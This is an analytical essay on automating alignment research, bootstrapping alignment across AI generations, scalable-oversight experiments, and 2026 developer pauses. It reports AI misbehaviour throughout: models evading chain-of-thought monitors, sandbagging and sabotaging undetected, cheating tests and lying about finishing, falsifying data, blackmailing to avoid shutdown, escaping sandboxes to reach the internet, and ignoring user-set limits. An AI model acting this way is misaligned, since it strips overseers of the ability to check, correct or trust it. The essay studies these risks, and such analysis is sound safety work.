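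AI-written research could contain errors that are especially hard to find, because training, as with RLHF, does not remove the mistakes that reviewers miss. AIs can also make mistakes that would not occur to a person, such as giving a test of scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Bowkis and colleagues point to some errors that are still easy to catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of cases.

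Pieces of evidence can also share a weakness. Suppose people initially put the chance that the next model is scheming at 50%, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AIs behave, and the papers are worthless if that theory is wrong. If there is a 10% chance that it is wrong, the chance of scheming falls only to about 5%. Another thousand papers based on that theory would leave it at about 5%.

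The 12,000 AIs in the optimistic estimate might all be copies of one model, with the same training and blind spots, so their 100,000 years of work could be much less informative than the same amount of work by different people. Developers could use several models trained in different ways, but these would still learn from much of the same data, and their human reviewers would share biases too.

People would also have a great deal to read. Suppose each year of labour produced one paper, and each paper took a person a day to check. Two months of the estimated work would then produce 100,000 papers, and checking them all in the same two months would take about 2,400 people. Bowkis and colleagues warn that reviewers under this pressure would check less carefully. They suggest regularly having an AI replace a large body of research with a few new experiments that capture its findings, and scoring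 the AI on whether another AI can predict the original conclusions from those experiments. People could then read much less. If an AI instead chose the most important papers for them, they would have to trust its choice.

Leike has proposed a way to test how much AI can help with such checking. He told Filan that researchers could plant a subtle flaw in a piece of work, show people either the original or the flawed version, and measure how often AI assistance helps them notice the flaw. They could also train a copy of the AI to tell the two versions apart. If the copy recognised flaws that the assistant never mentioned, this would suggest that the assistant could detect flaws that it didn't report. The test works on tasks where nobody knows the right answer, because researchers only have to know that they made the work worse. Filan worried that an AI might learn to write criticism that merely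 sounds right to people, and Leike agreed that whether this happens was one of the main things his team had to find out.

### Which field gains more from automation

Leike argues that alignment would gain more because its research community is smaller, but this depends partly on how companies divide AI labour. Suppose a company has 1,000 capabilities researchers and 50 alignment researchers, and gets automated researchers equivalent to another 20,000 people. If it gives half to each group, capabilities research gets 11 times as much labour as before and alignment research gets about 200 times as much. If it divides them in the same proportion as its existing staff, both groups get about 20 times as much. With the 80/20 split from the optimistic estimate, capabilities research gets 17 times as much labour and alignment research gets 81 times as much.

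That advantage lasts only as long as more labour produces more progress. Suppose AI can do 99% of capabilities research but only 90% of alignment research. Capabilities research could then go up to 100 times faster and alignment research at most 10 times faster, however small the alignment community was at the start. In two months, capabilities research could make up to 17 years of progress at its old pace, and alignment research less than two. The workload premise is most likely to be true in this case.

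Leike acknowledged in 2022 that an alignment MVP might be close to a system that speeds up capabilities research more than alignment research, because the two fields share engineering work. If AI masters that engineering before it can decide which questions to pursue, both fields will benefit, but alignment research will have more work left that only people can do. Lermen goes further in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, arguing that automation will speed up capabilities much more than alignment.

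The results so far are consistent with this concern. Agents have beaten people at reducing alignment failures that can be scored, but have done poorly at open-ended research. These results do not show how large the gap is, and Chen and colleagues wrote in Anthropic's August study that it is hard to measure whether automating alignment research speeds up progress toward aligned AI. Open-ended capabilities research is also hard for AI, and better research judgement would help both fields.

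Alignment research may not need to go as fast as capabilities research if each new generation of AI needs only a modest amount of new alignment work. Two years of alignment progress in two months could be enough for a small step in capabilities but far too little for a jump to superintelligence. If alignment research fell behind, a company could move AI labour to it from capabilities research, which would help if alignment was short of labour or chips. If alignment was short of people able to direct and check the work, the company would have to slow capabilities research to give them time.

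## Whether each generation of AI can align the next

The succession premise is that alignment does not carry over from one generation of AI to the next. Leike answers that people don't have to align a superintelligence directly, only the next model, which he called "GPT-N+1" in a 2023 conversation with Wiblin.

His reasoning resembles a proof by induction. If people can align a model that is as good at alignment research as they are, that model should be able to align a successor that is a slightly better researcher, and that successor should be able to align the next one. Enough repetitions would produce an aligned superintelligence.

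Leike added the requirement that researchers make enough progress at each step to be confident that the next model is aligned well enough to do alignment research. The plan then needs small steps and enough research at each one instead of a stable period.

### What has to hold at each step

For one generation to align the next, three conditions have to hold.

1. Trust: the current model does honest alignment research, including when nobody can check it.
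2. Judgement: the current model, working with people, can tell whether a somewhat more capable model is aligned.
3. Transfer: the methods that aligned the current model still work on the more capable one.

Trust is hard to establish because, as Leike told Wiblin, while people are watching, a model that wants to help looks the same as one that is pretending. Researchers have some advantages, since they can look inside the model, erase its memory and compare what it says in different situations. But if they still end up trusting a disloyal model, they can't rely on any of the models that follow, because it could vouch for a successor that shares its aims.

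Judgement and transfer can fail separately. If a training method stops working and developers notice, they can look for another. The dangerous case is when both fail, because the next model is then misaligned but appears fine.

Soares's sharp left turn, in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains while its alignment does not, would stop alignment methods from transferring from one generation to the next. Moving slowly through the period of roughly human-level AI would not prevent this. Suppose a company releases a slightly better model every year, and the turn comes with the eighth. Researchers will have spent seven years studying models whose good behaviour holds up, and they will have designed all their tests on those models. More time before the turn would give them more evidence of the same kind. The step from the seventh model to the eighth could look small in computing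 power or test scores but be very large in what the model can do.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a milder version. Transformer quotes him as writing that problems seem particularly likely when AI goes from less to more powerful than humans, because the range of things it could do, including hiding its actions, then expands radically. If he is right, that part of the chain is much riskier than the rest, and success in the earlier steps is weak evidence that it will go well.

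### The odds over many steps

A chain of steps can fail even if each step is likely to succeed. The table shows the chance that every step succeeds if the steps are independent.

| Chance that each step succeeds | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

If a company halves the size of each step from one AI generation to the next, it takes twice as many steps, so the risk of each step has to fall by about half to keep the total risk the same.

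The steps are probably not independent, because the same company would be using similar methods and tests on models that learned from much of the same data. A reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* adds that human science is trustworthy largely because separate groups correct one another's mistakes, and that copies of one model would be much worse at this.

For a given chance of success per step, this kind of correlation makes it more likely that every step succeeds. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a company's methods work on every generation and a 5% chance that they work on none. Each step still has a 95% chance of success, but the chance that all ten succeed is 95% instead of 60%.

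But correlation makes it harder for a company to catch its mistakes. Suppose each step independently goes wrong 5% of the time, and developers notice and repair four out of five failures. Then only 1% of steps fail for good, and a chain of ten steps succeeds about 90% of the time. If the model doing the checking has the same blind spots as the model it checks, developers might notice and repair only one failure in five, and the chain would succeed only about 66% of the time. So correlation helps a company whose methods are right from the start but hurts one that relies on finding its errors, which is the position AI companies have mostly been in.

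The risk of failure could also grow with each step, because people can check less and less. If it starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point per step, a chain of ten steps has only a 57% chance of success.

### Experiments with a weak teacher and a strong student

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), published by OpenAI's Superalignment team in December 2023, tested a single step. Nobody had a superhuman model to experiment on, so the team used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman AI. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new questions, which it often got wrong. Then they trained the large model on those labels. They also trained a second copy of the large model on correct answers, to show how well it could do without errors in its training labels.

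The 2023 experiments scored a badly taught large model on a scale where 0 means it did no better than the small model and 1 means it matched a perfectly taught large model. Results varied a great deal by task. In 2026, Anthropic's agents raised the score to 0.97.

- On 22 sets of language questions, a model at the level of GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 taught it. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when the team also rewarded the student for sticking to its own confident answers.
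- On chess puzzles, the student recovered more than 40% when the teacher was only a little weaker, and almost nothing when the teacher was much weaker.
- On predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the student recovered about 10%, and almost never more than 20%. Of the three tasks, this is the closest to real alignment training, because companies use such predictions as the reward in RLHF.

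Burns and colleagues also tested bootstrapping, in which the small model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one still, which taught the largest. This clearly helped on chess, where the problem was the size of the gap between teacher and student. It helped only a little on the language questions and not at all on human preferences, where students did badly even when the gap was fairly small. Small steps therefore seem to help only when the size of the gap is the problem. The team concluded that simple bootstrapping would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

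The experiment may be easier than the real problem. The large student models had read a great deal of text by capable people, so they had already seen good answers to questions like these. A superhuman AI may have no examples of superhuman work to learn from. None of the students was trying to mislead its teacher either, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a stronger model can be trusted.

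*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, derives bounds on how well the student can do and traces the main limits to the quality of the teacher and the training objective. It also warns against training the student for too long on weak labels, because the student begins to learn the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues had seen this happen when the gap between the models was large, with accuracy often rising and then falling during the first pass through the training data. In a chain, each generation teaches the next, so a poor teacher limits every generation after it.

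### Oversight as a contest

The stronger model might work against its overseer. In a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, weak language models judged strong ones. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the study as finding that oversight can work but fails when the gap in ability is too large.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly oversight breaks down. They set up four games in which one AI, Houdini, tries to escape oversight and a usually weaker AI, the Guard, tries to stop it.

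- Mafia: five villagers try to find the one player among them who is secretly eliminating the others.
- Debate: two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge has to pick the right one.
- Backdoor Code: one model hides a malicious flaw in a program, and another inspects the code.
- Wargames: a fictional company's AI tries to escape while a monitor tries to keep it in.

They rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games in eleven. They then calculated how likely a chain of Guards would be to keep control of a model 400 points more capable than the first Guard, with the number of steps that worked best in each game. The chance was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames, and it was lower for larger gaps. Even the Debate figure is poor, because a judge who guessed would be right half the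 time.

In Debate, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading the judge, so greater capability helped the judge more. In Backdoor Code, it helped the attacker more, because more capable models more often wrote flaws that worked, though they were no better at disguising them.

The formula also shows when small steps help. The table applies it to a total gap of 400 points and assumes that extra ability helps both players equally. The Guard's advantage is the lead it would have over a Houdini with the same general ability.

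| Guard's advantage | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% | less than 0.1% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% | 31% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% | 88% |

Splitting the climb into steps helps only if the Guard already has an advantage, and then only up to a point, because every extra step is another game that the Guard can lose. The size of the advantage matters far more than the number of steps. This suggests that a company that wants to bootstrap could look for checking tasks that favour the checker even against an equally capable opponent, such as those where a flaw is much easier to confirm than to hide.

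The formula is probably too pessimistic about very small steps. It treats each step as a separate contest, but a model almost identical to its predecessor probably behaves almost the same way. The experiments are also limited, because Engels and colleagues told the models to misbehave instead of training them to, used models from 2025 and earlier, and tested only single steps. They note that errors in a real chain of steps could build up or cancel out.

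They also calculate how long control would last if every round carried the same risk of permanent failure. At 5% per round, the chance of still having control falls to half after about 13 or 14 rounds, and at 1%, after about 69. Thirteen rounds would take more than three years if each were a three-month training run, but only about three months if each were a weekly model update.

### What recent generations showed

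A March 2026 experiment at OpenAI tested the transfer condition. Reasoning models write out their thinking, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and companies use other models to read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI researchers, including Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that described this monitoring as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. In the experiment, OpenAI ran 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks to see whether they could control their written reasoning, for instance by avoiding certain words. Bishop (2026), in *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking*, reported that they mostly could not, and that OpenAI took this as a sign that monitoring was still viable.

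Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could detect misbehaviour from Astra's chain of thought. Astra's success rate at controlling its own reasoning was 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. Astra could also do much harder tasks without writing any reasoning, and the UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the length of task it could manage this way may have grown about tenfold. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without detection and sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may be mostly confined to misbehaviour that needs little thought.

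OpenAI had not found out why Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. The company was fairly confident that it had not directly rewarded or penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning, and quite confident that the architecture was not responsible. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) still feared that other companies would copy and extend the architecture until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

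The loss matters especially for automated alignment research. OpenAI pointed out that if a model did poor safety research on purpose, people who saw only its actions could not easily tell the sabotage from an honest failure. OpenAI also warned that similar declines in future generations would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

By other measures, Astra was better aligned than its predecessor. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, and its monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Security Institute found no case in which Astra sabotaged AI safety research without prompting. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave both models a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in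 36 of 100.

But Astra was also more likely to notice that it was being tested. It wrote that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo's tests, it did so in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo therefore did not treat the low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence of whether Astra was aligned. OpenAI partly addressed this by excluding every task where either model had written that it might be in a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. But that check depends on models writing down their suspicions, and Astra's written reasoning had just become a less reliable guide.

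The next model was worse in some respects. In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, it was better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users had set, and it sometimes turned to outside tools when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* could not identify which evaluations these were.

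GPT-6.1 was, judging by its name, a small step from GPT-6, so small steps do not guarantee that alignment carries over. Training the model to persist through obstacles may have weakened its respect for limits, since Jain described the two as hard to balance, but OpenAI was still investigating. But OpenAI found the problem before the public release, as the judgement condition requires, and the chain can continue after a failure that shows up in tests.

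None of this was full bootstrapping, because people still directed the work. The closest to a deliberate step was an experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which training data from Claude Sonnet 5 brought an early version of Opus 4.8 close to the released model's audit score. So one generation could do most of the work of aligning the next while people could still check the result.

### Leike's optimism and Hubinger's doubts

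In a January 2026 post, Leike based his optimism on how well developers had coped with this kind of regression. In early 2025, he was worried enough to write an internal memo at Anthropic, because companies were using much more reinforcement learning and several of the resulting models cheated on coding tests or lied. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 set a record for deception. By January 2026, he thought the memo had not aged well. Extra training data had reduced one kind of misbehaviour, which included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, to "essentially 0" from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. When Anthropic removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, the model became less suspicious and better aligned.

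This was a partial failure of transfer, which developers noticed and repaired. Leike expected them to keep catching and fixing such failures because the path to an automated researcher looked like a series of small improvements, so companies could adjust their safeguards as they went. But he said that alignment was still "on easy mode", since people can read and understand what current models produce. Once they can't, he wrote, improving alignment would feel like raising a score on a test that you can't look at and don't fully trust.

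Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, centred his argument on that limit in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (late 2025). He thought current models were pretty well aligned and called automating alignment research a very good plan, but he did not think developers had yet met the problems that could make alignment hard. People can still check what models do, so they can tell whether a fix has worked. The misaligned models researchers had found were easy to identify because their written reasoning showed their bad intentions.

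Hubinger gave two reasons to expect later models to hide misalignment better. First, more capable models are better at hiding things, and were already getting better at recognising tests. Second, a weak language model can't convincingly play the character of a superintelligent AI, so training favours characters that resemble AIs from fiction, whose misbehaviour is crude and obvious. As the model improves, training would start to favour its best guess at how a real superintelligence behaves, and a misaligned character of that kind would be much harder to catch. The second argument implies that alignment could fail to transfer without a sudden leap in ability, since the character could change gradually over several generations.

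Hubinger's greatest concern remained training on long-term tasks in the real world, such as running a company. This would reward a model for gaining resources and influence, and might give it lasting goals of its own. The model would then have a reason to behave well in training so that developers did not change those goals. In early 2024, he had put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this at 20–25%, and he later said that developers had barely begun to encounter it. He had become less worried that learning to predict text would by itself produce a misaligned model, and had cut his estimate from 5–10% to 1–5%.

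Hubinger did not think people could leave the hard problems to automated researchers. Developers may have to solve some of them to align the automated researcher in the first place. People who have not worked on them won't know what to ask for or whether the answers are any good, and in a race there might be no time left at the end to solve them. He put a lot of weight on interpretability, because a capable model may get better at acting aligned in a test without getting better at suppressing the thought that it is acting.

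Astra's results partly support both Leike and Hubinger. Its lower rate of serious misbehaviour fits Leike's view that developers keep repairing what goes wrong. The loss of a monitoring method that OpenAI had called viable six months earlier is the kind of change Hubinger expected. The two men mostly agree about the past and about where the danger lies. Ryan Greenblatt told Transformer much the same, that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are qualitatively very superhuman.

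The succession premise looks false as a claim about every generation. Developers have carried alignment methods across several generations, fixing them as needed, and the models have mostly improved. The premise is much more plausible as a claim about what happens once people can no longer check the results, a point no experiment has yet crossed.

### An untried method

The writer Michael Dickens objects to bootstrapping without identifying a particular step that would fail. In his view, a company that adopts the plan admits that it can't solve alignment itself, yet intends to solve a problem of unknown difficulty with a technique nobody has ever used, when failure could kill everyone. He thinks people should assume that an unfamiliar problem is harder than it looks and that an untested technique works less well than they hope. On this view, the company's confidence is unjustified even if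 critics can't find a specific flaw.

Dickens compares the companies to a space agency that wants to reach the moon before anyone has invented metalworking. Its rockets are made of wood and burn up, but it is confident because it has moved from maple to oak. Dickens is criticising the kind of evidence that Leike relies on, since steady improvement in current models may not lead to a method that works on a superintelligence. He thinks a company could defend the plan better by admitting that the plan may well fail but arguing that rivals would build superintelligence with worse methods. He disagrees with this argument too, and complains that companies do not make it in their published plans.

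The best reply is that each generation lets developers test bootstrapping on a real model before the end, and so far the mistakes have been survivable. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough, wrote that alignment is easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from it. According to Transformer, he thinks no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage because training one takes a great deal of capital, models improve fairly slowly during training, and progress has been extremely smooth.

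This is a good answer as long as mistakes are survivable and visible. It justifies taking the next step and checking the result, which is more than Dickens allows, but it does not justify committing to reach superintelligence this way, because the method will be untested when it reaches the first generation that people and their AI assistants cannot check. Garriga-Alonso's reasons also depend on the pace of AI progress. If AI research speeds up sharply, models could improve much faster than he assumes, and a company would have less time to learn from one failure before it built the next model. Bootstrapping then works only if the company is willing to stop when it can no longer tell whether the last step succeeded.

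## How developers have answered, and whether they would slow down

The no-slowdown premise is that developers will not pause or slow down long enough for alignment research to finish. A developer could prove it wrong by not building more capable models for a while, or by continuing to build them but moving chips and people from capabilities research to alignment. A company gives up less by moving resources than by stopping, and moving resources was OpenAI's original answer.

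### OpenAI

In December 2022, Leike argued that automation would make it much easier to shift effort between capabilities and alignment. Once AI did a significant share of the research, a company could move GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, from capabilities to alignment whenever its alignment techniques fell short. He added that asking for extra resources was much easier than asking colleagues to stop work they were excited about. One critic of OpenAI's plan found this remark worrying and took it as a sign that the alignment team lacked the support from company leaders to stop a project.

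According to Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*, which reproduces part of the post, Leike also stated the stricter principle that developers always have to show a new system is sufficiently aligned, and cannot instead ask for proof that something has changed since earlier systems. A company following this rule would stop whenever it lacked that evidence, even if nobody had found a problem.

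In May 2024, Fortune reported that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% of its computing power that it promised its Superalignment team in 2023. About half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team said that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, although the team's use never came close to 20%. Leike made a similar complaint when he resigned. The report suggests that extra resources were harder to get than he had thought. Automated alignment researchers would run on the same chips as everything else, so a company that relied on them would face the same choice, on a larger scale, between using chips for alignment and using them for other work.

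OpenAI made no firm promise to wait in those years, though it had written that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe, as Filan reminded Leike in their interview. In April 2025, it said it might change its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). It said it would not do so lightly and would keep its safeguards at "a level more protective".

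OpenAI's position became firmer in 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September, the company wrote that it could not assume alignment progress would keep pace, and that it would slow or stop developing any system it could not sufficiently safeguard. On 30 November, Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, went further by proposing to limit superintelligence.

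*AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, describes a series of thresholds that companies could cross only after proving their safeguards. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing, according to UA.News' Chinese-language article *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. Altman and Brockman want to track capability with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki conceded that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Perplexity may also miss much of the relevant capability, because reinforcement learning can make a model a better researcher without making it better at predicting text.

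OpenAI has also published some evidence on Leike's 2022 claim. On 7 August, it restricted work on Astra to more secure computing environments. Over the next week, the GPUs it allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of that drop, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%.

Leike was right that a company can move computing power quickly, but OpenAI's researchers seem to have moved it to training and experiments on other models. The figures do not show how much went to alignment. OpenAI concluded that computing power freed by new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". A rule that restricts one model could therefore leave the rest of a company's capabilities research running at almost full speed.

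### Google DeepMind

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers say they do not expect AI progress to stop at the human level, because they looked for principled arguments that it would and found none. They do assume "approximate continuity", meaning that AI's general abilities improve fairly smoothly, without large jumps, as developers add computing power, data and research effort.

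DeepMind's researchers make no such assumption about calendar time. Suppose that every tenfold increase in research effort improves AI by the same amount. If people take a year to supply that increase and automated researchers take a month, progress is equally smooth relative to effort but twelve times as fast in calendar time. The researchers consider it plausible that AI will speed up its own development, and warn that developers might then have "very little calendar time to react".

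Continuity lets developers test their methods on each generation and correct mistakes, so that they only have to prepare for the improvements they can foresee. DeepMind's researchers would accept some surprises under three conditions:

- Sudden improvements are not too large. A model does not go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step.
- They are not too frequent, so that developers can afford to deal with each one.
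- They are not too general. If only one skill improves suddenly, the lack of other skills will probably still limit what the model can do.

DeepMind's researchers supported the assumption with evidence from past models. Researchers have predicted scores on broad sets of tests to within 20 percentage points when computing power increased tenfold. Abilities have sometimes appeared abruptly on single tasks, but DeepMind's researchers found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to over 90% accuracy, and at least two of these involved roughly ten times more training compute. They took the possibility that some level of coherent reasoning might produce many abilities at once more seriously, though they thought it unlikely.

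An unexpected gain in one skill can still matter a great deal. Astra suddenly became better at controlling its own written reasoning, and OpenAI's monitoring depended on models lacking that skill.

DeepMind's answer to fast progress is to use AI to speed up safety work too. Progress that is sudden in calendar time would then be more gradual relative to the AI labour spent preparing for it. This is the idea of having enough research per step, and it needs no long period at the human level. But it works only if the company assigns enough AI labour to safety and people do not delay the work. The researchers also point out that bootstrapping is possible only with an aligned model. Containing a misaligned model could prevent severe harm, but would not make it try its best to align its successor. If a developer could contain its best model but not trust it, alignment research would slow to nearer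 human speed, and the developer would need to slow down for much longer.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has been the most explicit about wanting more time, but it has weakened its promise to pause. In February 2026, it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires for more capable models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

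A practical argument for the change is that if one company stops while others continue, the most capable models will come from the companies that did not stop. But if every developer adopts the same condition, nobody has to pause in a close race, which is when developers have the least time. OpenAI's 2025 clause about rivals' safeguards has a similar effect.

In June, Anthropic called for an option to slow down. In September, Amodei asked for "an extra year or two" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The four largest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Employees of AI companies had already written a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*.

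Amodei published a second part on 30 November, in which he again called for laws and also explained the delay to Anthropic's next model. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and safety for the next generation than it had reached. He said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

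### What an extra year or two would buy

The table compares the lengths of time that Anthropic has adopted or asked for. It shows how many years the same human staff would need, without AI, to make as much progress.

| Length of time | AI does 90% of the work | AI does 99% of the work | AI does 99% at 50 times human speed, with every step in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.4 years | 4 years | 1.3 years |
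| Six weeks | 1.2 years | 12 years | 4 years |
| 90 days | 2.5 years | 25 years | 8 years |
| One year | 10 years | 100 years | 34 years |
| Two years | 20 years | 200 years | 67 years |

The first two columns of results are again upper limits. MIRI's "several generations" might mean 90 years of work, which would fit into two extra years only if AI did about 98% of it. If the necessary work comes to ten years, automating 90% of it would be enough.

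Leike's hopes seem to involve less time than Amodei asked for. The wiki page *Jan Leike* summarizes his January 2026 argument, in which automated researchers put thousands of researcher-years into the problem in a few months. Carlsmith does not expect companies to manage very long pauses and worries that a sustained global pause would be hard to achieve. He thinks that if developers can hold back only a little, a great deal depends on whether they can safely automate alignment research.

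The extra time is worth much more once AI can do most of the research. If AI did only half of it, a year would produce at most two years' worth of human research. The agents of 2026 could not do open-ended research well, so a pause then would have produced mostly human research, with a lot of AI help on engineering. That could still be useful, for example to improve the methods for checking later models, but it would not provide the rapid automated work the plan depends on. A company would do best to save most of its extra time for the human-level period, when its rivals would also be moving fastest and a pause would put it furthest behind.

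Amodei also wants Congress to slow the loop itself. He proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one, with limited exceptions for safety work. Over six generations, those waits would add 12 to 18 months if companies would otherwise use each model immediately. That is close to his extra year or two, and it would give alignment researchers some time with each generation.

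Anthropic's 14-day rule is a smaller version of this. During the two weeks, its staff may still use the new model for safety, alignment and security work. UA.News reports that Amodei compared the rule to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. The rule could also give alignment a larger share of AI labour. If the company in the optimistic estimate from the discussion of MIRI's essay assigned all its AIs to alignment for 14 days, it would get about 115,000 years of work, slightly more than if a fifth of them worked on it for two months. People would still have to direct and check that work, and older models could continue with capabilities research.

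A wait, like a long training run, does not stop each generation from being far more capable than the last, and bootstrapping also needs small steps. OpenAI's thresholds are meant to limit the size of each step. A company with only the waits might have three months to align a model much too far beyond its predecessor, while one with only the thresholds might rush from one threshold to the next. The two proposals complement each other, but no law requires either.

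### The pauses of 2026

Developers did slow down several times in 2026.

| Developer | What stopped | When | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Still on hold on 18 August, restarted 28 August | At least 10 days |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
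| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next flagship model | November to January | At least six weeks |

The first pauses followed the Hugging Face attack and the finding that Astra might be critically dangerous at hacking. Axios, in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), called the Astra delay perhaps the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. Heath, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), wrote that OpenAI had also shifted resources toward safety.

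OpenAI required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and said it was moving safety and alignment work to its new secure environments before other research. Its staff also had to set aside computing power for monitoring, equal to about 20% of what the monitored model activity uses. This amount grows as researchers use the models more, so it is harder to neglect than a single promise about the chips OpenAI had secured by 2023.

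The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Earlier in the year, a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

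These pauses show that developers sometimes slow down, but they are short. At the recent growth rate of METR's task-length measure, a six-week delay amounts to about half a doubling if nothing makes up for it. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its delay, and Amodei said this would recover some, but far from all, of the lost time.

They also mostly gave developers time to work on containment. OpenAI needed to repair its computing environments, and an engineer can tell fairly quickly whether a particular hole has been closed. Alignment research has no such clear endpoint. Anthropic's delay is closer to what the plan needs, because the company stopped after deciding that its alignment standards were too low, without waiting for an accident. Amodei's commitment to extend the delay makes its length depend on results as well as a date.

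Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing is about companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than about a fixed delay (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). But a company that chooses its own standards can also decide when it has met them. Axios noted that nobody could be sure OpenAI or Anthropic would give themselves enough time, and that several people who had led safety work at OpenAI had recently left.

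### Why companies might not hold back

Dickens also objects that companies may never really try bootstrapping. They already assign most of their human researchers to capabilities. If it made sense to use most human-level AIs for alignment, he argues, it would make sense to use most human researchers that way too. He expects companies to divide AIs as they divide their staff, with a large majority working on capabilities and a small minority on safety.

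Dickens expects this to continue mainly because of competition. When the first company builds human-level AI, he argues, the second will be at most a few months behind, so the leader will say that competition still prevents it from switching. Companies could reply that today's AI is far from dangerous and that they will change their priorities when that is no longer true. Dickens would believe this more readily if they already put safety first when doing so was expensive.

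One reader replied that a company might not have to change its priorities. If it spends 5% of its resources on alignment both now and when it has human-level AI, the alignment workforce will become more powerful as the problem becomes harder. That might be enough, depending on how hard alignment is compared with capabilities. The same reader thought that pausing capabilities at roughly human level for even a few years would massively improve the odds but was unlikely to happen.

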